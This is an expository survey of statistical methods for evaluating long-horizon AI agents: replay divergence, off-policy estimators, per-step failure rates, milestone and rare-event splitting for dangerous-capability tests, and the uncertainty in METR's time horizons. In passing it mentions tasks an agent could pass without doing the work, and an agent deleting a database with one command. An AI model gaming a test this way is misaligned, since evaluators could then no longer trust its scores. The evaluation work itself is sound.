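*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly real agents' actions diverge from a recorded run. The experiment used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, on software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla stopped a recorded run at 30% or 70% of its length, rebuilt the environment by repeating the recorded commands, and let either the same model or the other one continue. The table shows the average share of the remaining recorded steps that the continuation matched before its first different action.

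| Recorded model and stopping point | Other model continues | Same model continues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, at 30% | 3% | 27% |
| 4 billion, at 70% | 34% | 63% |
| 14 billion, at 30% | 8% | 74% |
| 14 billion, at 70% | 39% | 86% |

Even the same model often diverged from the recorded path, so divergence alone does not make a record unrepresentative. The relevant figure is the extra divergence after a change of model, which was large in every row. After an early change, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in about three-quarters of cases, compared with 35% and 6% when the same model continued. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.75, the bound $T\varepsilon$ exceeds 1 at the second step.

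Gonuguntla also tested whether logs could predict the outcome when one model replaces another partway through a run. The prediction was the result of the new model's own recorded run on the same issue. It was wrong in all five cases where either the prediction or the real outcome was a success, while always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. The models solved at most 3% of the issues in their original runs, so there were few such cases. Five are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that this kind of prediction can fail.

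An evaluator can also use the branching method on its own, by starting the new agent from a recorded situation and letting it finish. This gives a real outcome and requires only part of a run. In the experiment, 707 of 708 environments were rebuilt exactly. The result still describes the new agent's performance only from situations that the old agent reached.

### Direct tests of off-policy evaluation

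Direct tests on language-model agents are scarce. The most extensive is Liu, Xiong and colleagues' *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026). They used four benchmarks, covering question answering, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. For each new agent, they created versions that took a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, then tested how well each estimator ranked these versions using only other agents' records. At 50% random actions, the log trajectory weights reached magnitudes of 18 to 35 nats, depending on the benchmark. A magnitude of 35 nats corresponds to a factor of more than $10^{15}$.

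The table gives the rank correlation with the true scores, averaged over six comparisons. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one.

| Estimator | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Direct value model | −0.07 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Learned model of the environment | 0.82 |

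The importance-sampling methods failed even though the evaluators supplied the old agent's token probabilities, which are often unavailable in practice. Liu and colleagues attribute the high correlations of self-normalized weights, and so their apparent advantage, to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent. The learned model is Liu and colleagues' own method.

Its result is encouraging but limited. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, and the 95% interval for one of those comparisons ran from −0.91 to 1. The versions differed mainly in how often they acted at random, so ranking them from least to most random would probably have worked well too. The estimated scores could also be inaccurate even when the ranking is correct. The study provides little evidence about separately trained agents of similar quality, which are usually the ones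 developers care about comparing.

Tests are lacking partly because evaluators can usually run the new model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) observes that generating text is cheap and expert grading is the main expense, so it runs the new model and saves on grading. This argument is weaker for agents that work for days. For such cases, Liu and colleagues suggest using records to rank the candidates and doing a small number of fresh runs on the best ones and those hardest to tell apart.

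## Fresh runs when success or failure is rare

Fresh runs carry no weights, and their absolute error does not grow with length. The success rate itself can still shrink exponentially. If an agent has to get every step right, and does so with probability $q$ each time, independently of the other steps, it completes an episode of $T$ steps with probability

$$p = q^T.$$

With $q = 0.99$, the probability of success $p = q^T$ is 37% at 100 steps, 0.004% at 1,000 and about 2 in a billion at 2,000. On average, it takes $1/p = q^{-T}$ runs to see one success, which is about 3 runs at 100 steps, 23,000 at 1,000 and 540 million at 2,000.

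### When a tiny error is still too large

Suppose an evaluator runs the 1,000-step task 100 times. Almost certainly every run fails, and the estimate of zero is off by only 0.004 percentage points. An absolute error this small is good enough for many decisions, but not for assessing a dangerous capability, because an agent can try again. Over 100,000 attempts, the same agent would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Estimating the success rate $p$ to within about 10% of its value takes roughly $100/p$ runs, or 2.3 million.

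Length has the opposite effect on rare failures. If each step has a small chance $f$ of ending in disaster, an episode of $T$ steps has about an $fT$ chance of ending in disaster, as long as $fT$ is well below 1. Longer episodes therefore fail more often, and the total number of steps needed to see a failure stays near $1/f$. If $f$ is one in a million, the evaluator needs about a million steps, whether they run 10,000 episodes of 100 steps or 100 episodes of 10,000.

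A failure too rare to show up in an evaluation can still happen often in deployment. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a fault that affects one response in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day, but an evaluator who samples 100,000 responses would probably never see it.

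### From one step to a whole episode

An evaluator who cannot do enough long runs might measure $q$ on short ones and raise it to the power $T$. The result is very sensitive to $q$.

| Success per step | Success at 1,000 steps | Success at 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.998 | 14% | 0.0045% |

The two values of $q$ differ by a tenth of a percentage point, but the values of $p$ they predict differ by a factor of 2.7 at 1,000 steps and 150 at 5,000. Since $\log p = T \log q$, any small relative error in $q$ produces one about $T$ times as large in $p$.

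More data on single steps can fix this, at a cost that does not grow exponentially. Let $f = 1 - q$ be the failure rate per step. Observing $m$ independent steps gives $f$ a standard error of about $\sqrt{f/m}$, so the relative error of $q^T$ is about $T\sqrt{f/m}$ while that number is small. For a relative error of 10%, the evaluator needs

$$m \approx 100\,T^2 f.$$

With $f = 0.001$ and 5,000 steps, $m$ is 2.5 million steps. Full runs that stop at the first failure would take about 15 million steps to reach the same precision. At 10,000 steps, extrapolation needs 10 million steps and full runs need 2.2 billion. The number of steps needed for extrapolation grows in proportion to $T^2$ instead of exponentially, but the method works only if steps fail independently and $q$ is the same at step 5,000 as at step 50, which short runs cannot test.

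### A half-life for agents

The best-known case for a constant failure rate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. Ord measured the length $t$ of a task by the time a person needs for it, so the failure rate is per human minute and not per step of the agent. If the rate is constant, success falls like the number of surviving atoms in a radioactive sample:

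$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a one-hour half-life has a 25% chance on a two-hour task and 3% on a five-hour one.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have two free parameters instead of one. Ord called for a formal test. The exponential model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered the difference within the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports 80% lengths that are a quarter to a sixth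 of the 50% lengths across models, so the exponential model's prediction of about a third is consistently too high.

People deviated from the model much more clearly. They succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes. Alternatively, the curve may mix people of different ability, each with their own constant rate.

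If agents fail at a constant rate, the natural explanation is that a task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents rarely recover from a failed one. Agents would also be highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 52 seconds for an agent with a one-hour half-life.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

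The usual way to relax a constant rate is the Weibull curve from survival analysis, which adds a shape parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\big(-(t/s)^k\big).$$

The scale $s$ sets how quickly failures come. With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and with $k$ above 1 it rises. In February 2026, Ord stopped assuming a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a reanalysis of METR's data in which $k$ was below 1 for every model. The models' values clustered around 0.6, and the value for people was 0.37.

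The curves' predictions differ little near the 50% horizon but greatly far from it. If an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, a constant failure rate predicts 0.1% success on ten-hour tasks, while a Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ predicts 6%. The 99% horizon is 52 seconds with the constant rate and 3 seconds with the Weibull curve. According to Ord, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull one. METR compared the curves on tasks left out of the fit and found that the Weibull and most versions of its own curve did about equally well, so the data don't yet show which of these predictions is most accurate.

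A falling curve across tasks is also weak evidence about what happens within any one task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour of length, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The failure rate is constant within every task. The average success rate is 50% at one hour and 41% at two hours (the average of 81% and 1%). Someone who saw only these averages would conclude that the chance of failure falls from 50% in the first hour to 18% in the second. It appears to fall because the runs that survive the first hour are mostly on easy tasks. Ord had already raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

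Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, made the point exact. In Zhao's model, task $i$ has its own difficulty $Z_i$, and an agent completes it with probability

$$p_i = \exp\!\big(-Z_i\,(t/s)^k\big).$$

If a Weibull curve fitted across tasks has a shape of 0.6, the shape $k$ within tasks can be 0.6 or higher. The failure rate may therefore fall, stay constant or rise as the agent works, and testing more tasks would not show which.

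Repeated runs of the same task can, under this model. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is

$$p_i^2 = \exp\!\big(-2Z_i\,(t/s)^k\big) = \exp\!\big(-Z_i\,(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k\big),$$

which is the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. With a constant rate that factor is 2, with a falling rate it is larger, and with a rising rate smaller. In the example with easy and hard tasks, two runs at one hour both succeed 41% of the time, exactly the rate for one run at two hours, which correctly points to a constant rate.

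Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling rate. When Zhao used pairs of runs launched at different times, so that a shared technical fault could not make them agree, the interval lay entirely on the side of a rising rate for the five strongest models in the older release and for three of five models in the newer one. With all pairs of runs, but only the tasks that people had been timed on, this was true of none of ten models. Another analysis of the same data, which Zhao cites, found that the 50% horizon for four successes in a row is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one, whereas a constant rate would make it 4 times shorter.

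These results weaken the claim that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but they do not establish that agents become more likely to fail. Zhao's test assumes that long tasks are no more varied or difficult than short ones, apart from their length, and that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a longer one. If difficulty for an agent grows faster than human working time, the test will show a rising failure rate even though nothing gets worse during a run. Distinguishing between these explanations would require repeated runs of the same task, cut off at several lengths.

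### Recovery and bad runs

Even a correct count of errors per step can give the wrong $q$, because agents repair some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps and repairs nine errors in ten before they do harm. One step in 1,000 is then fatal, and the agent completes 37% of 1,000-step tasks. An evaluator who counted every error as fatal would predict 0.004%. METR read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked. Step accuracy has therefore probably become a worse predictor of whether a whole run succeeds.

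Errors also cluster in some runs. Suppose half of all runs start well, with a failure rate of 0.05% per step, and half start badly, with 0.15%. The average is 0.1%, so $q$ is measured as 0.999 and the predicted success rate for 5,000 steps is 0.7%. The true rate is 4.1%, nearly all of it from the good runs. Such differences between runs can only make the prediction too low, because for $T$ above 1 the function $q^T$ curves upwards, so the average of $q^T$ is at least as large as the average $q$ raised to the power $T$. Within a run, however, an early slip can make later ones more likely, and a $q$ measured on short runs is then too high.

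Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how a model's inconsistency changes with the length of its work. They gave a model each question or task at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias, which comes from consistently wrong results, and variance, which comes from results that differ between attempts. They measured inconsistency as the share of the error that is variance. For a single test that the model passes with probability $p$, the total error is $1 - p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share is $p$. The error is therefore all bias on a test that the model always fails, and 90% variance on a test that it fails once in ten attempts.

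The share rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions for every 2025 model tested, on science questions, software issues and safety questions. It also rose within tasks. Among runs on the same software issue, those with more actions than the median were less consistent than the shorter ones, although the two groups had similar average scores. Accidental slips that accumulate over a run would produce this pattern, whereas an agent that lacks a skill should fail the same way every time. However, a run may also become long because something has already gone wrong. The measure describes final results, so it does not give a failure rate per step.

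*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared success on short and long tasks in 23,392 episodes with ten models. The average success rate fell from 76% on the short tasks to 52% on the very long ones, but the drop was 46 percentage points in software engineering and only 3 in extracting structured information from documents. A failure rate measured on one kind of task is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another. The study also compares the variance of scores on long and short tasks. Some increase in variance on the long tasks is automatic, because a pass/fail score varies most when the pass rate is near 50%. Going from 76% to 52% raises the variance of a single score by 38% even if the agent becomes no more erratic.

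### Estimating a task in stages

An evaluator can avoid both the exponential number of runs and the assumption of a constant $q$ by splitting the task at milestones. The chance of finishing is the chance of passing the first stage, times the chance of passing the second after passing the first, and so on. The evaluator estimates each factor from a separate set of runs and multiplies the estimates.

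Take ten stages, each with a success rate of 0.5. The whole task then has a success rate of $p = 1/1024$. With 1,000 full runs, the relative error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} = \sqrt{\frac{1023}{1000}} \approx 101\%,$$

and there is a 38% chance that no run succeeds at all.

With 100 runs of each stage, the estimate of a single stage has a variance of $0.25/100$. Dividing by the square of its mean, 0.25, gives a squared relative error of 0.01. Because the ten estimates are independent, their mean squares multiply, and the relative error of the product is

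$$\sqrt{1.01^{10} - 1} \approx 32\%.$$

The staged design also requires running fewer stages in total. Full runs that stop at the first failure attempt about two stages on average, so 1,000 of them take as much work as 2,000 stage runs. If the agent carries on after a fatal mistake without noticing, they take as much work as up to 10,000 stage runs. The gain comes from the later stages, which the full runs hardly test, as only about two of the 1,000 reach the last one.

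The advantage grows quickly as tasks get longer. With 20 such stages, $p$ is about one in a million. Estimating $p$ with a relative error of 32% would take 10 million full runs but only 4,000 stage runs, 200 for each stage.

### Starting where the agent would not have been

The calculation assumes that each stage starts from states the agent could have reached by itself, and that each state appears as often as the agent would reach it. States that the evaluator prepares by hand may be better than the agent's own, for example if an expert's clean code replaces the agent's untidy code. If prepared states raise the success rate of each of the nine later stages from 0.5 to 0.6, the final estimate is $1.2^9$, or about 5, times the true value. The estimate can also be too low, if the agent finds the expert's work unfamiliar and would have done better with its own.

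The remedy is to start each stage from states saved in runs that passed the previous stage, but this makes the estimates less precise. Suppose 40% of the agent's successful first stages end in a tidy state and 60% in a messy one, and the second stage succeeds 90% of the time from a tidy state and 20% from a messy one. With 100 runs of each stage and about 50 saved states, chance variation in which states were saved nearly doubles the variance of the estimated success rate for the second stage. If only three or four runs pass a stage, the estimates for all later stages depend on those few states.

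### The milestone tests of 2024

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this method to language-model agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate the probability that an agent could complete tasks that models of the time nearly always failed, such as setting up its own infrastructure. They divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent at each milestone with a human-written solution to all the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates.

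When the agent could not pass a milestone at all, they used expert best-of-N. At every step, the model produced $N$ possible continuations, ranked by the probability it gave them, and an expert chose the first one that seemed to make progress. Choosing the continuation at rank $i$ multiplied the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete, so that the estimates could be checked against 100 full runs of each task. Later stages started from the agent's own earlier successes. When a full run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the milestone estimates agreed with the true rates on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were too low, and on seven tasks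 the true rate fell outside the interval. Agents had reached the right answer by routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. Underestimating is the dangerous kind of error when testing for dangerous capabilities, and the underestimates are probably worse on open-ended tasks, which offer more routes.

Expert best-of-N did worse, with estimates that were too low on every task and had little relation to the true rates. Its formula cuts the estimate by at least half at each step, even when the expert accepts the model's top-ranked continuation, so the estimate shrinks exponentially with the number of steps however well the agent does. An agent that did everything right over 20 steps would get an estimated success rate of about one in a million.

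*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) later examined what milestone tests imply when an agent can try many times. It used one of the 2024 records, in which an agent had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, and calculated how many attempts at single milestones the agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps each milestone it has passed. For a small success rate $p$ per milestone, $k$ milestones and $B$ attempts, the chance of finishing is about $Bp^k$ in the first case and $(Bp)^k/k!$ in the second, so it rises much faster with the number of attempts when progress is saved.

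Their calculation assumes that success from a prepared state is at least as likely as success from any state the agent reaches itself, whatever happened earlier. They stress that milestone tests do not check this assumption, and give an example where it fails. Suppose some hidden circumstance is present in a fraction $r$ of cases, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Separate tests of two milestones each show a success rate of $r$, so multiplying them gives an estimate of $r^2$ for passing both. But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true rate is $r$. With $r = 0.01$, the estimate is one hundredth of the true rate.

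### Copying the promising runs

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the simulation of rare events in physics and engineering, where researchers have long used multilevel splitting. This method uses a score to track how close a run has come to the event, rather than a fixed list of subtasks. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive form that raises the required score level by level. At each level it discards the samples that fall short, copies the others, and varies the copies at random so that they differ. The probability of the event is the product of the fractions that survive each level.

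In the related weighted ensemble method, Liu and colleagues let a language model write many responses in parallel and pause at fixed points. They sort the unfinished responses into groups according to how likely each seems to lead to the rare event, and then give every group about the same number of places. Promising responses, which are few, get copied, and some of the many ordinary ones get dropped. To keep the estimate honest, each response carries a weight. If a group has total weight $W$ and $n$ places, a response with weight $w$ fills each place with probability $w/W$, and every place gets the weight $W/n$. The expected weight passed on to its copies is

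$$n \times \frac{w}{W} \times \frac{W}{n} = w.$$

Copying and dropping therefore change nothing on average. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the event, and it is unbiased however badly the groups are chosen. Every continuation begins from text that the model wrote itself, unlike the prepared starts of 2024. Liu and colleagues found the method more efficient than plain sampling in tests such as estimating how often a model writes a toxic story. To use it on an agent, the evaluator has to copy the agent's environment along with its transcript. This is easy for files in a container but impossible once the agent has emailed a real person.

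Poorly chosen groups don't bias the estimate, but they can make its variance as large as plain sampling's or larger. The ideal score for an unfinished run is the probability that it will end in the rare event. As *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out, at the start of a run this probability is what the evaluator is trying to estimate, and training a model to predict it requires examples of the event, which are scarce. Liu and colleagues avoid the extra training by using signals from the language model's internal activations, but this requires access to those activations. Some events also happen without earlier signs. If an agent that has been working normally deletes a database with a single command, no earlier state scores higher than any other, and splitting has no advantage over plain sampling.

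## What METR's time-horizon intervals show

METR's estimates of time horizons have become less certain as agents have taken on longer tasks. For o3, an OpenAI model that could do two-hour tasks about half the time, the 95% interval ran from 74 to 201 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, which could do twelve-hour tasks about half the time, it ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The intervals widened because the best agents had nearly reached the end of METR's task set. Trajectory weights produce a similar growth in uncertainty, but METR uses fresh runs, which carry no weights.

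### From human times to an interval

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals, typically about four per task, to make timed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used a value from an expert instead. Each agent attempts every task six to eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

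For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of the human time $t$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The curve crosses 50% at $t = h$, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$. Each task's weight in the fit is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

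The interval comes from a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by resampling the existing data. The computer draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of $h$ form the interval. It shows how much the estimate might change if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. It does not account for errors in the human times or a wrong choice of curve, because every repetition uses the same human time for each task and the same type of curve.

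### How the intervals changed

The table gives METR's results for eight agents. Most come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which compares the January set with an earlier set of 170 tasks. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Agent | Tasks in set | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper bound ÷ lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
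| GPT-4 (first version) | 228 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 228 | 60 min | 32–106 min | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 228 | 101 min | 58–170 min | 2.9 |
| o3 | 228 | 121 min | 74–201 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 170 | 173 min | 81–411 min | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 228 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 289 min | 110–1,268 min | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 4.3 |
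| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h | 12.5 |

All rows except the last predate a correction in March 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

In the 228-task rows, the ratio in the last column first falls, from 4.3 for GPT-4 to 2.7 for o3, although o3's horizon is about 35 times as long. It rises again only for agents whose horizons approach the longest tasks in the set. If longer tasks were inherently harder to measure, the ratio would rise throughout these rows.

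The two rows for Opus 4.5 are the best evidence for the cause. Between the two measurements, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the ratio fell from 11.5 to 4.3. METR had also moved to new testing software, but running the old tasks on it still gave an interval of 106 to 1,258 minutes, so the change of tasks narrowed the interval. Opus 4.6 then did much better on the new set of 228 tasks, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been on the old set.

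In May 2026, METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

### Where the tasks run out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the larger set has no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks in the larger set that should take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

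A horizon is well determined when the data show success on shorter tasks and failure on longer ones. METR's fit for Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes the slope $\beta$ about 0.6. The predicted success rate is then 81% for one-hour tasks and still 37% for 30-hour tasks, the longest available. If a bootstrap draw leaves out a few of the hard long tasks, the fitted curve may not reach 50% until well beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks to constrain it. The interval is therefore lopsided, with an upper bound 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task, and a lower bound a little under half the estimate.

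Running the agent more often on the same tasks would hardly narrow the intervals, because repeated attempts at a task often have the same result. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. In data on 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The type of curve METR uses would predict about 60% if attempts were independent.

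A rough calculation shows that more attempts at the same tasks would barely reduce the uncertainty. Suppose Opus 4.6 passes a third of the 31 long tasks every time, fails a third every time and passes the rest half the time. The standard error of its average success rate on these tasks is 7.6 points with six attempts per task, and would still be 7.3 with unlimited attempts. A 95% interval then extends about 15 points either way, and on a curve this shallow, a 15-point shift at the crossing moves the horizon by a factor of about 2.8. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in both directions.

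About 15% of the tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time, up from 0–50% for Opus 4.5.

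Opus 4.6's scores on these public tasks are probably genuine, rather than a result of having seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The model is also strong on other optimisation tasks. The example shows that a handful of tasks can account for nearly five hours of a twelve-hour estimate.

### The assumed curve

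Strong agents occasionally fail very short tasks, although the logistic curve predicts that they almost never will. If an agent passes 90% of a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9%, that result is so improbable under the model that the fitted curve becomes much flatter. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and, for the strongest agents, crosses 50% at a longer one.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. This change only turned failures into successes, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. METR corrected a similar distortion in March 2026. The fitting program had penalised steep slopes, which slightly flattened every curve and made the strongest models' horizons too long.

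METR also tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, some used a Weibull curve, and others assumed no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In METR's tests, a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. For Opus 4.6, that version gives a horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes.

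Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared slope but replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. This improved predictions for left-out families on all 12 of their measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For models with horizons in the flat region, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, because a bootstrap that keeps the type of curve fixed doesn't account for uncertainty about the curve's shape.

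For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's new curves nearly coincide with the shared-slope logistic. This agreement offers limited reassurance because all of these curves share a slope, and adopting a shared slope has the largest effect on the estimate for Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may follow a different pattern beyond 30 hours, with new flat or steep regions. Nobody can check this without longer tasks.

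### Noise in the human times

METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, and their times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. If four people succeed at a task, averaging their times partly cancels the errors, and METR's noise model implies that 80% of such averages are within a factor of about 1.6. But METR has human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

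Even if the errors are equally likely in both directions, they can bias the result. The tasks at the very top of a noisy list are there partly because their lengths came out too high, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than METR assumes, and the strongest agents' 50% horizons are too long. METR tried two corrections:

- Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.
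- Adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizon changed and extrapolating back to no noise lowered Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts the likely reduction for the best models at about 30%, but cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

Together, the second correction and the restriction to private tasks lower Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the lower end of its interval.

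Another correction has the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, but when someone gives up after ten hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than this average. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. It is therefore unclear whether METR's estimates are too high or too low overall.

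In the same analysis, including the random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks largely cancel. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. Such an error could arise if METR's professionals were all faster or all slower than the experts the scale is supposed to represent.

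The trend over time is more robust than the horizons themselves. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every agent's horizon is too long by that factor, but the time that horizons take to double stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. An error that depends on task length would affect the doubling time. For example, if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and progress would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the necessary data.

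Changing the tasks affects the trend more than changing how human times are treated. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. One GPT-4 version's horizon fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Many uses of an agent require far more than 50% reliability, but a 99% horizon would be much harder to measure. Suppose an agent passes every one of $n$ different tasks of about the same length. To conclude with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of such tasks, the evaluator needs

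$$0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

or about 300 tasks. Repeated attempts at fewer tasks are no substitute, because their results tend to agree. Finding the length at which success drops below 99% would take a similar number of tasks in each of several bands of length. METR has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to 30 hours.

Almost all of the tasks would have to be free of faults. If a scoring program error makes just one task impossible to pass, the evaluator needs about 470 tasks instead of 300. If 1% are impossible, no agent can score above 99%. This standard is difficult to meet. In the January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work.

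Reading the 99% horizon off the fitted curve doesn't solve the problem either, because a few failures on easy tasks change the estimate by a factor of more than ten. For Opus 4.6, the horizon is about 20 seconds on METR's curve. With the altered data, in which the agent passes every task under 15 minutes, it is about 4 minutes.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones.

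*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour task is longer than anything in the January set, so the new tasks extend the range METR can measure. Faisal gives no intervals, so it is unclear whether the new estimates are more precise. The result for Opus 4.5 suggests that the longer tasks should narrow the intervals for agents whose horizons fall well inside the new range. However, the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, and METR's usual bootstrap leaves out errors in those estimates, so a narrower interval could overstate how much accuracy has improved.

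Adding more similar tasks would not make the interval apply to other kinds of work. Faisal cites a comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, based on data from inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam estimated the 80% success horizon on the companies' own work at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as high. Those gaps are larger than the width of any interval in the table, and they come from the choice of what to measure.

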